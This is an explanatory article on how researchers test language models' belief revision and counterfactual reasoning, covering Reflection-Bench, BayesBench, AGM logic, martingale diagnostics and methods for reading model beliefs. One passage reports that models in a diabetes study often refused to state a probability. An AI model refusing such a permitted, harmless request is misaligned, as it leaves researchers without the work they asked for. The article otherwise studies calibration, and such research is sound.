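# Testing whether language models revise their beliefs and reason counterfactually when feedback contradicts them

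## What these tests ask of a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the continuations resemble the training data, and then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many of those tasks take several steps, in which the model makes a forecast, picks an option or runs a command, and then receives feedback from a user, a database or a simulated world. Sometimes the feedback contradicts the model's earlier output. A belief-revision test creates such a contradiction on purpose. The experimenter works out how far the new evidence should move the model's belief, then measures how far the belief actually moves.

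In this work, a model's "belief" is whatever its stated probabilities, choices or internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) imply about a hidden fact. This definition doesn't require the model to be conscious. Under-revision means changing a belief less than the evidence warrants, and over-revision means changing it more.

### Fixed weights and a growing transcript

A deployed model's weights normally do not change during a conversation, so the model learns nothing from its users. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. This also applies to chatbots that seem to remember someone. Claude, for example, keeps chat information in a separate database and consults it when needed, according to *Teaching AI to learn* from the news outlet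 Transformer.

The text given to the model does change from turn to turn. According to Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, the service by default keeps nothing between requests, so the customer's program sends the full conversation every time, including the model's earlier replies, unchanged. At the tenth turn of a task, the model computes its answer from the instructions, the evidence, the feedback and its own nine earlier answers, so any revision has to come from reading that text.

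Researchers call the ability in-context learning. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, contrast it with in-weights learning, which happens in training. What happens inside the model is less settled. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) mentions that reading the context might amount to Bayesian updating, which adjusts probabilities by the rules of probability theory, or to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the best-known result for the Bayesian account concerns an ideal predictor trained on one kind of artificial data, under stated assumptions, so it does not cover arbitrary prompts. If the account held everywhere, there would be little left to test, because a model with sensible starting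 assumptions would automatically revise its beliefs by the right amount.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested the dependence on the transcript directly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, a record of 64 coin tosses and blocked all later computation from accessing the first 48. The prediction's response to the record fell to 0.34 of its original size, and the resistance to new evidence that the record produced fell to 0.29. Yet the model had processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 accessible, so it could in principle have carried a running count forward. Li, Wu and colleagues propose that models keep no such count and re-estimate from the text each time. The blocking experiment is thin support for so general a claim because it covers only one model, though their other experiments point the same way.

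A model's earlier wrong answer stays in the transcript and may bias the next answer towards it, which is called anchoring on earlier outputs. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that all six small models it tested became more likely to repeat a failed command when the transcript included the command and its error message. Anthropic also lets customers write the model's past turns, so a tester can change a single reply in a conversation and compare what the model does next, which nobody can do with a human subject.

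Some experimental systems update their weights during use. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) compares a frozen model that sees a whole document, a frozen model that sees only the end, and a model that updates some of its weights as it reads the whole document and then answers from the end alone. The difference between the last two scores shows how much of the document the model stored in its weights. Someone testing such a system could no longer assume that the transcript contains everything the model has learned.

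### One turn of the loop

The tests share a cycle. The model makes a prediction and acts on it, and the environment returns interactive feedback, which is information that responds to the model's own action, query or prediction. The difference between this feedback and what the model expected is the prediction error. The model then revises its belief and predicts again. In *Reflection-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the whole cycle "reflection" and build seven tests around it.

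One of the tests, for example, is a forecasting game. The prompt tells the model it is a forecaster at a weather station with two instruments, one of which is active each day. The model sees today's weather and the active instrument, forecasts whether tomorrow will be sunny or rainy, and then learns the actual weather. The weather usually stays the same the next day when one instrument is active and usually switches when the other is. Each rule fails one day in ten, and the prompt does not reveal the rules.

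Suppose, for simplicity, that the only open question is which instrument goes with which rule, and that the model starts out 70% confident (an invented figure) that instrument B means "stays the same". Today is sunny and B is active. The model should put the chance of rain at 34% (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), so its best answer is "sunny". If it then rains, the prediction error is 0.66, the difference between 1 and the predicted 0.34. Rain was nine times more likely if B means "switches", so the odds in favour of that rule rise from 3:7 to 27:7, or about 79%. The model's confidence that B means "stays the same" should drop from 70% to about 21%.

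A model that still gave the old rule 60% would have under-revised. Dropping the rule to zero would have been over-revising, because even under the old rule, a rainy day is expected one time in ten.

### Beliefs, forecasts and what-ifs

The same rainy day supports three different questions, and discussions of these tests often run them together.

The 79% is the probability that a particular rule governs instrument B. The chance of rain on a second sunny day with B active is slightly lower, about 74%, because even the right rule sometimes fails.

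A counterfactual question is about the day that has already happened. Had instrument A been active that day, with everything else the same, would it have rained? Assume that the exceptional days would have been exceptional whichever instrument was on. If B means "switches", the day followed the rule, and A would have kept it sunny. If B means "stays the same", the rain was an exception; A would have meant a switch, and the exception would have cancelled it. Either way it would have been sunny, so the answer is certain even though the rule is still in doubt. For a new sunny day with A active, the chance that it stays sunny is only 74%. A model could forecast well and still get the counterfactual question wrong if it answered as though the question were about a future day.

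Forecasts also don't show how firmly a belief is held. Li, Wu and colleagues give the example of two coins, one that has landed heads once in two tosses and another that has landed heads twenty times in forty. An ideal observer who starts with no preference among possible biases predicts heads with probability 0.5 for both. If each coin then lands heads once more, the first prediction should rise to 0.6 and the second to about 0.51.

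They measured this firmness in nine open models of 8 to 397 billion parameters as the number of new tosses the old evidence was worth. For 64 old tosses, the right answer is 64. When the models saw the tosses written out one by one, the evidence was worth only 20 to 53, so the models revised too readily. When they saw a summary of the counts, it was worth anywhere from 9 (revising too much) to 151 (revising too little). The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Reasoning helped a great deal. When three of the models wrote out the counts before answering, the figure was between 58 and 67 for both formats. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came out near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the full record.

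### Reflection-Bench and its seven abilities

Reflection-Bench combines these abilities in one framework. Its first version appeared in October 2024 and covered 13 models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented a later version, covering 16 models, at the machine-learning conference ICML. They call its subject "epistemic agency", roughly the capacity to build, adapt and monitor beliefs about a changing environment. The team, based mainly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Mental Health Center, split this capacity into seven dimensions and borrowed a task from human psychology for each.

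| Dimension | Task | What the model has to do | Easy and hard settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Weather prediction task | Learn how two instruments affect tomorrow's weather | Rules hold with probability 0.9; 0.8 |
| Decision-making | Wisconsin card sorting test | Match cards by a hidden rule that changes without notice | 72 trials; 90 trials |
| Perception | Oddball paradigm | Comment on a passage in which one sentence does not belong | None |
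| Memory | N-back | Say whether a letter matches the one *n* steps earlier | *n* = 2; *n* = 4 |
| Counterfactual thinking | Double-choice Iowa gambling task | Pick a card deck, see the result, then keep or change the pick | Two decks lose with probability 0.1; 0.2 |
| Belief updating | Probabilistic reversal learning | Choose between two options whose reward rates swap midway | Better option pays with probability 0.8; 0.7 |
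| Meta-reflection | Meta-bandit task, the authors' extension of reversal learning | Notice that the rewards swap on a fixed schedule | Swap every 2 trials; every 4 |

The 16 models were o1-preview, o1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI; Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku from Anthropic; DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1; QwQ-32B-Preview and four sizes of Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba; and Grok 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They date from 2024, if R1 is dated by the paper's citation, and newer models have replaced them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average on the easy settings, 68.78 out of 100. The average excludes the meta-bandit task because no model found the schedule. Li, Wang and colleagues also simulated a million random players for each of the five tasks where that made sense, and no model beat 95% of them on all five.

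The tasks do not seem to separate the abilities cleanly. The 2025 paper presents each task as isolating one ability, but the first version said that tasks and abilities do not correspond strictly, and that card sorting and reversal learning both need flexible belief updating. N-back strains a person's working memory, but a model has every earlier letter in its transcript and only needs to find the right one. Three models scored 100 on the easy setting in at least one answer format, while others fell below the 58% that comes from saying "no" every time, even though they also had every letter available. The gambling task raises a similar doubt, because asking for a second pick after the model sees the result is looser than asking a counterfactual question in the sense above.

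### Could the models have memorised the answers?

These tasks all come from published psychology, so descriptions of them are surely in the training data. Testers can guard against this by drawing new values for each task's parameters. A model may have learned from a textbook that the rewards in a reversal task swap at some point, but with new values it can't have learned in advance which option is rewarded first, how often it is rewarded, or when the swap comes. New values are needed because the benchmark's code and default settings are public, and a later model could have learned from them that the swap comes at the halfway point.

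Li, Wang and colleagues looked for a model that had seen an unusual amount of such material. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, had taken Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, with over 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. N-back, weather prediction and the Iowa gambling task were among them. If familiarity inflated scores on Reflection-Bench, Centaur should have beaten its base model. It did worse, with 46.34 against 55.17 on the easy settings and 44.20 against 51.35 on the hard ones. (Centaur's five easy scores actually average 47.88, which does not change the comparison.)

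This is only partly reassuring. Centaur was trained to reproduce people's choices, mistakes included, and it's unclear why that should raise a score that rewards correct answers. On weather prediction it beat the Llama model at both levels, 47.51 to 34.58 and 46.16 to 40.58, though with so few runs this could be noise. It's also unclear how well Centaur follows instructions. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports a test that replaced the task instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than specialised cognitive models did on all four tasks tried. A model that relies so heavily on patterns in past responses might do badly on Reflection-Bench for reasons unrelated to leaked answers. Drawing new parameters for every run protects better against leaks.

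### The steps of a test

The work falls into a natural order.

1. Compute the correct belief state, that is, what the evidence so far supports, with a formula or a program that never consults the model.
2. Choose a way to read the model's belief and use it both before and after the surprise. Stated probabilities, choices and activations can disagree.
3. Produce the contradiction. The simplest way is a reversal, an unannounced change that makes the previously better choice the worse one.
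4. Try corrections as well: amend or withdraw evidence that the model has already used, and include cases in which the right answer stays the same.
5. Move to simulated worlds, software tools and scientific problems, where surprises look more like those of real use and the correct revision is harder to compute.
6. Ask counterfactual questions about the same episodes, and compare the answers with the revisions.
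7. Rerun the episodes with the model's own earlier answers removed or altered, to see whether those answers were holding it back.
8. Rule out duller explanations. A model can fail because it misread the instructions, and it can pass by following a crude rule such as dropping any choice that has just lost.

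## Working out what the model should believe after the surprise

When feedback contradicts a forecast, it is usually obvious which way the model should revise its belief, but harder to work out how far. A tester who hasn't worked that out can't tell under-revision from over-revision. The method depends on the evidence. If outcomes are random with known probabilities, Bayes' rule gives an exact figure. If each observation rules out some explanations with certainty, a program can track the ones that remain. If the evidence consists of plain statements that may contradict one another, logicians have a theory of how to give some of them up.

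### Bayes' rule and a losing streak

One of two slot machines pays out on 80% of pulls and the other on 20%. The model is told the two rates but not which machine has which. After some wins, it assigns a 95% probability to the left machine being the better one, and then pulls on the left machine start to lose.

A loss on the left has probability 0.2 if the left machine is better and 0.8 if the right one is. By Bayes' rule, each loss on the left multiplies the odds that the right machine is better by four.

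| Losses in a row on the left | Odds, left to right | Probability that the left machine is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19:1 | 95% |
| 1 | 19:4 | 83% |
| 2 | 19:16 | 54% |
| 3 | 19:64 | 23% |

A rational player switches after the third loss. A model that switches after one loss has over-revised, and a model that still pulls the left lever after five has under-revised, because by then the probability that the left machine is better is below 2%. Switching earlier would not teach the model more, because in this set-up a pull on either machine is equally informative. The threshold depends on the payout rates. If the machines paid out 70% and 30% of the time, each loss would be weaker evidence, and a rational player would switch after the fourth.

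The calculation also assumes that the better machine stays better. Suppose the machines have a 5% chance of swapping win rates before each pull, and the model knows this. It should then move its belief towards 50% before every pull. The 95% becomes 90.5%, and the first loss lowers it to 70%. The possibility of another swap lowers it to 68%, and the second loss to 35%, so the model should now switch after two losses. Even a 1% chance of a swap would be enough to change the answer, since without swaps the belief is only just above 50% after two losses. If the chance were more than one in six, the model should switch after a single loss.

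A reversal test includes an unannounced swap, so it's unclear what swap rate the model should expect. A tester who assumes no swaps will mark a model as over-revising if it switches options after two losses, even though the model was only allowing for a small chance of a swap. The cleanest fix is to state the swap rate in the prompt. Otherwise, the tester can compute the correct belief for several plausible rates and count a choice as a mistake only if it is wrong under all of them.

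Sometimes the tester's calculation uses information that the model never had. In one *BayesBench* task, the Bayesian calculation used full distributions of film ratings while the model saw only averages, as Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge.

The same beliefs can also score differently against two defensible references. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* compared 1,084 beliefs that Llama-3.1-70B stated during two-player poker with two calculations, one based on the cards alone and one that also used the opponent's actions. The beliefs were closer to the card-only answer, but by only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the model neglected the betting, though the evidence is weak because the difference is small and the second calculation depends on an assumption about how the opponent plays. Other errors are harder to attribute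 to the choice of reference. The model gave "trash" hands a 17% probability when the reference gave 66%, and its updates were three to six times too large, with almost no relation to the strength of the evidence.

### Crossing out hypotheses and bringing them back

Suppose a hidden rule decides which numbers light a lamp, and the tester has given the model four candidates: even numbers, multiples of 3, numbers above 10 and numbers below 20. The model tries 8, and the lamp lights, which excludes "multiples of 3" and "above 10". It then tries 7, and the lamp lights again, which excludes "even" and leaves only "below 20". A short program can make the same comparison after every turn to find the correct belief state without any probabilities. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a finite set of hypotheses in this way to check a model's belief exactly at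 each turn.

Now the tester tells the model to disregard the result for 7 because the lamp was faulty. "Even" becomes possible again, since the result for 7 was the only evidence against it. The result for 8 still excludes the other two candidates. If the tester had withdrawn the result for 8 instead, the case would have been answer-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same after the evidence changes, because the result for 7 excludes all three losing candidates by itself.

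To get these cases right, the program has to store the observations and recompute the list of hypotheses each time. If it deleted hypotheses as they failed, it would have no record of which ones to restore. Computer scientists have worked on this kind of bookkeeping since at least 1979, when Jon Doyle described truth maintenance systems. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) summarises these as systems that track the justifications of beliefs as assumptions change.

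Withdrawing a result is different from reporting the opposite result. If the tester says that the lamp actually stayed dark at 7, that rules out "below 20" and leaves only "even". In the slot machine example, the model gives the left machine 23% after three losses. If the tester withdraws the third loss as a recording error, the belief should return to 54%, but if the third pull was really a win, it should rise to 83%.

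Elimination is Bayes' rule with every probability set to 0 or 1, so it only works when the evidence is free of noise. In the weather game described earlier, the right rule fails one day in ten. A program that crossed out a rule at its first failure would drop the right one within ten days 65% of the time, and would then mark a model that sensibly kept it as under-revising. The list of candidates also has to include every rule the model could reasonably consider. "Numbers below 15" fits both lamp results as well as "below 20" does, and a model that hasn't been shown the list would be right to consider it. The program also doesn't rank the rules that remain. If two are left and the model prefers the simpler one, the tester can't call that an error unless the prompt made them equally likely.

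### The logic of giving up beliefs

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the dominant theory of belief revision, known by their initials as AGM, in 1985. It treats a belief state as a set of sentences together with everything that follows logically from them. As *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) points out, a reasoner in AGM either believes a sentence or doesn't, with no degrees of confidence. This suits a model that works from a case file or company policies, where a new document contradicts an old one and nobody has assigned a probability to either.

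The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives six basic postulates, or requirements, for revising beliefs in response to a new sentence.

| Postulate | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Closure | Believe whatever follows from your beliefs. |
| Success | Accept the new sentence. |
| Consistency | Don't end up with a contradiction, unless the new sentence contradicts itself. |
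| Inclusion | Add nothing beyond the new sentence and what follows from it together with your old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If the new sentence contradicts nothing you believe, add it and keep everything else. |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences have the same effect, however someone words them. |

The six postulates require surprisingly little when the new sentence contradicts an old belief, even though the theory is based on minimal change. Vacuity no longer applies, and because every sentence follows from a contradiction in classical logic, Inclusion no longer excludes anything. A reasoner who learned that a shop shuts at five instead of six could forget everything else and still satisfy every postulate.

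The postulates also don't pick out a single right answer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob infers the second from the first and his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob doesn't. Both are reasonable, although they started with the same beliefs. *Belief Revision*, a critique of the theory, makes the general point that a set of beliefs doesn't determine how it should be revised, because revision also requires a ranking of the alternatives. A test prompt therefore has to make clear which statements are basic and which are conclusions from them, or the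 test may mark a reasonable revision wrong.

Revision adds a sentence to a set of beliefs, while contraction removes one without asserting its opposite. Contraction is therefore the right operation when a source withdraws a report. If a traffic service retracts its claim that a bridge is open, the model should stop believing that the bridge is open, but a model that concludes the bridge is closed has over-revised. Under the Levi identity, revising by a sentence means first contracting by its negation and then adding the sentence.

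Contraction has its own postulates, and philosophers dispute one of them, Recovery. It requires that a reasoner who gives up a belief and then regains it also regain every other belief lost with it. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child at all. A reliable source later confirms that she had a child. Recovery would bring back both the son and the daughter, though the only evidence for them was the novel. A tester who withdraws evidence and then reinstates part of it should therefore recompute the expected beliefs from the basic statements, as the lamp program does. Versions of the theory that work from a list of basic statements instead of the full set of consequences don't have to satisfy Recovery.

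*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, turned the theory into a test with 2,400 synthetic scenarios of controlled logical complexity. It checked Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and a sixth requirement it calls Preservation, which says that unrelated beliefs should not change. All seven models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. Over several successive revisions, the models kept information that the scenario had retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but deteriorated faster over several.

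Not all of the most noticeable faults in these results violate the 1985 AGM postulates. The forgetful reasoner above drops every unrelated belief and still satisfies them. Logicians have proposed extra rules, compatible with AGM, that protect irrelevant beliefs. Keeping retracted information is a failure of contraction, which the postulates for revision don't cover. Both faults still show that a model handles evidence badly, which a user would want to know.

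The original theory barely covers sequences of revisions, so *AGM-Bench* also used four rules from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. Under one of these rules, if a later sentence contradicts an earlier one, the reasoner should end up as though the earlier one had never arrived. This is sensible when a customer corrects an address, but wrong when two equally reliable witnesses disagree, because under Bayes' rule their reports would cancel out and leave the belief where it started.

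AGM revision always accepts new information, as *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) notes. A model that rejects a user's claim that 7 times 8 is 54 therefore violates the Success postulate, which requires the reasoner to believe the new information. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, takes the strict view that people who violate the postulates are revising irrationally. But many logicians have built alternatives in which the reasoner first decides whether the new information is credible. Unless the prompt establishes that the information is reliable, a tester can't tell whether a model that rejects it is being stubborn or using good judgement.

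AGM also assumes that the world does not change while the reasoner learns about it. Suppose there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone reports that there is a book, the magazine is ruled out. If someone reports having just put a book there, the magazine may well be there too. Logicians use "update" only for this second case, in which the world has changed. A reversal is a change of this kind. The wins before it were real, so a model that still says the left machine used to be better is not holding an outdated belief.

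### Testing for rationality without the right answer

For many questions, such as whether a government will fall this year, nobody can compute the correct belief. A tester can still check whether a model's beliefs change in a rational pattern. The check relies on the martingale property: a rational reasoner's present belief equals the average of its possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

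The model that is 95% sure of the left machine should expect a win on the next pull with probability 0.77 (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2). A win would raise its belief to 98.7%, and a loss would lower it to 82.6%. Weighted by the probabilities of a win and a loss (0.77 and 0.23), these two beliefs average exactly 95%. They have to match its current belief, because if they averaged 97%, the model would already have reason to be 97% sure.

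A rational reasoner can't expect its next update to raise or lower its belief on average. It can sometimes predict the direction of the update, so the common summary that it can't is slightly loose. Here a rise is more than three times as likely as a fall, but the falls are enough larger to balance the rises.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a slope. They collect many pairs of earlier and later beliefs and fit a straight line to them:

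change in belief = slope × earlier belief + constant + error

A rational reasoner has a slope of zero. With a positive slope, high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, a pattern called entrenchment. With a negative slope, beliefs tend to drift back towards the middle, as happens when a reasoner overreacts to each new piece of evidence.

They measured the slope in six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from Reddit and decisions about scientific papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. A slope of 0.1 means a belief 10 percentage points higher gets an update 1 point higher at each step of reasoning. In forecasting, combinations with slopes further from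 zero had less accurate predictions.

Still, the experiment is weak evidence about how models handle surprises, because they were responding to their own reasoning and not to outside evidence. Another model judged their confidence from the text, so the slope could also be positive if the models simply tend to write cautiously at first and commit at the end. The instructions also made less difference than one would expect if the experiment measured stubbornness. The average was 0.082 when the prompt told models to stick to their initial view and 0.072 when it told them to think critically, a difference well within the margins of error.

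Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the same property differently. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a belief, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. Uncertainty is therefore highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational reasoner, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so the difference between the two, called excess movement, should average zero.

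Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a person who watches two fair coin tosses and forecasts the chance of two heads. Her belief starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty she has lost. A person shows too much movement if she keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain, and too little if she becomes very certain with hardly any movement. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand human forecasters of geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction.

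Both diagnostics assume that outcomes occur about as often as the reasoner's beliefs imply, and a test that deliberately contradicts those beliefs breaks this assumption. In the losing streak, the belief went from 95% to 83%, 54% and 23%. Movement was 0.19 and uncertainty rose by 0.13, so excess movement was 0.32. This looks like a large overreaction, although every step follows Bayes' rule. Under the initial belief, three straight losses would happen only about 3% of the time, and when outcomes are drawn at the stated rates, the other runs balance them out. The slope fails in the same way. If an ideal reasoner is shown one loss whenever it is 95% sure of either machine, its slope is about −0.28. To use these diagnostics, a tester has to draw outcomes at random from the stated rates and keep the unsurprising runs in the data.

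Both tests can also miss serious errors. A model that never changes its belief passes them because it shows no slope and no excess movement. Over a single step, a model that always moves half as far as it should also passes, because if the correct moves average zero, half of each move also averages zero. Augenblick and Rabin note that their statistic can't detect any error in an update that starts from exactly 50%, which is where many experiments begin. A tester therefore still needs an exact reference to check the size of a revision.

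Errors in reading the beliefs bias the results in the other direction. A reading that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one, which makes the slope negative and adds movement without reducing uncertainty. In a simulation by Augenblick and Rabin, random errors that mostly stayed within 2.5 percentage points inflated movement by only 0.6%, but errors of up to 10 points inflated it by 8.4%. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, added noise to the beliefs of a simulated ideal reasoner and got a slope of −0.035. The slope shrank to almost zero once they used each previous reading, which had its own independent error, to correct the calculation. Noise of this kind would have lowered the slopes that He and colleagues found, so it can't explain why they were positive.

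## Reading what the model believes before and after

Once the tester knows the correct belief, they need to compare the model's own belief with it. Four common ways to measure the model's belief are to ask for a probability, read the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, infer the belief from its choices, or train a small program to extract it from the activations. These methods can give conflicting results about whether the model has revised its belief at all. In the losing streak on the slot machine, an ideal player's belief falls from 95% to 54% over the first two losses, but its choice stays the same, so a tester who recorded only choices would see no revision.

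### Asking for a number

Asking the model is the easiest method. It takes one extra question and works with any model, including commercial ones whose activations outsiders can't inspect.

A capable model's stated probability is a good guide to its other answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Each model answered 16 prompts per case. One asked for a numerical probability, and the others asked for rougher judgements or decisions. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single number per case, the belief, drives all 16 answers. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the answers predicted how cases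 ranked on the others with a score of 0.8 to 0.95, where guessing gets 0.5. In the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. In weak models it provided much less.

These scores show that the stated probability predicts the model's other answers, but not that it matches the evidence. A model could state 60% whenever the evidence supports 80%, act accordingly, and still look coherent. Older models often weren't coherent. Zhu and Griffiths's *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) checked models' answers against equations that any consistent set of probabilities must satisfy, and found that the answers often violated them in the ways human judgements do.

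Asking a model for its belief can also affect its later answers, because the question and answer stay in the transcript and may anchor them. Asking in a copy of the conversation and then discarding the copy avoids this. The copy should include any reasoning the model has written so far. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the probabilities before and after a surprise follow unrelated pieces of reasoning, some of the apparent revision will come from this variation. Averaging over several runs reduces this effect.

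In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probability that a patient had diabetes. The models often refused, so the researchers used answer probabilities instead.

### The probabilities of answer tokens

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt says to answer A for heads and B for tails, the tester can read off the probability of "A" without asking the model to state a number. If the provider doesn't reveal these probabilities, the tester has to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Pal and colleagues drew 100 answers per question for their open models but didn't do this for the commercial ones because of the cost.

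One source of error is the letter used to label an action. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play games with two actions. The models often gave the better action a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but a much lower one when it was labeled B. When the labels were swapped, the preference followed the letter A rather than the action listed first.

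Samanta and colleagues cancel such effects in BayesBench by rotating the options. They ask the question once per option, shifting the letters each time so that every outcome takes every position once. They then average the results. Suppose a model's underlying probability for heads is 60%, but it adds 10 points to whatever is in position A and takes 10 from whatever is in position B. It will give heads 70% in position A and 50% in position B, and the average is 60%. The method also works with more options. The probabilities sum to one in every ordering, so the position effects must sum to zero, and they cancel in the average because each outcome receives each effect once. Five options need five queries, whereas trying every ordering would need 120.

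The proof assumes that a position adds the same amount to an outcome's probability, whatever that probability is. This can't hold near certainty, because a probability of 95% can't rise by 10 points. Averaging will therefore make very confident models look somewhat less confident than they are.

A deeper problem is that the probability that a model gives an answer can differ from the probability it assigns to that answer being true. If a model expects a coin to land heads 60% of the time and always gives its best guess, it should predict "heads" every time, so the token for heads will have a probability near 100%. Treating that token probability as the model's belief would make the model look wildly overconfident, even though its belief is correct. One of Smolin and Wilder's prompts avoids this by using ranges of probability as the answer options.

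The problem affects the diabetes experiment too. Pal and colleagues showed seven models some of the measurements in each of 767 patient records, took a reading, revealed the rest and took another. The models answered "T" or "F" to whether the profile would count as diabetic. The researchers also asked how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to compute what the second reading should have been. The actual second reading typically missed this value by about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (root-mean-square error). For every model except GPT-4o, the second reading predicted the diagnosis worse than the first. The models may have misused the evidence, but they may also have become firmer in their best guesses as the profile filled up, and the scoring penalizes firm wrong guesses heavily.

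### BayesBench

BayesBench relies on token probabilities throughout. Its design is based on a 1966 psychology experiment in which people watched someone draw poker chips from one of two bags and, after each draw, estimated which bag the chips came from. Samanta and colleagues built four environments on this pattern.

| Environment | Evidence, turn by turn | Hidden state | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
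| Coin flips | 100 flips | The coin's bias: 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | The next flip |
| Film recommendations | 50 ratings by one user | Which of four types the user belongs to | The user's rating of another film |
| Social judgement | Parts of a Reddit post about a quarrel | The facts, and the poster's style: neutral, conceding or defending | Whether the community blamed the poster |
| Medical triage | Symptoms, one message at a time | The illness, and the patient's style: accurate, exaggerating, minimising or fixed on a self-diagnosis | Urgency, on four levels |

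They tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Both families date from 2024, so the results may not carry over to current commercial models.

In the coin task, an ideal observer starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. The correct probability of heads on the next flip is then

(1 + heads) / (2 + flips)

Suppose the coin lands heads, heads, tails, heads. The last two columns are invented readings from a bold model and a timid one.

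| Flip | Correct probability of heads next | Bold model | Timid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Heads | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Tails | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Heads | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The mean absolute error is the average distance from the correct value in either direction. It is 0.14 for both models, although one revises too much and the other too little. A tester has to look at the readings turn by turn to see the direction of the error.

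In the experiment, the readings for the three coins separated as the flips accumulated, and more clearly in larger models. Small models' readings often stayed too close to the middle, while large models' readings often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Miscounting can't fully explain these errors, because the prompt included the running totals of heads and tails. The size of the error also depended on how the flips were divided into messages. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the mean absolute error was 0.26 with one flip per message, 0.15 with ten, and 0.18 with all hundred in one message.

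The overshoot in large models has another possible explanation. The prompt told them to predict the next flip and answer only A or B, so a model that was better at following instructions might have given its best guess more firmly. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their readings depend on the format of the question and don't measure the belief directly. Asking the models to state a probability in the same conversations would help separate the two explanations.

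For questions with several possible answers, BayesBench uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. On the scale used here, 0 means that the two agree exactly and 100 means that they don't overlap at all. Suppose the correct chances of one to five stars are 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 20%. A model that gives each rating 20% scores 25, while a model that puts everything on four stars, the best single guess, scores 60.

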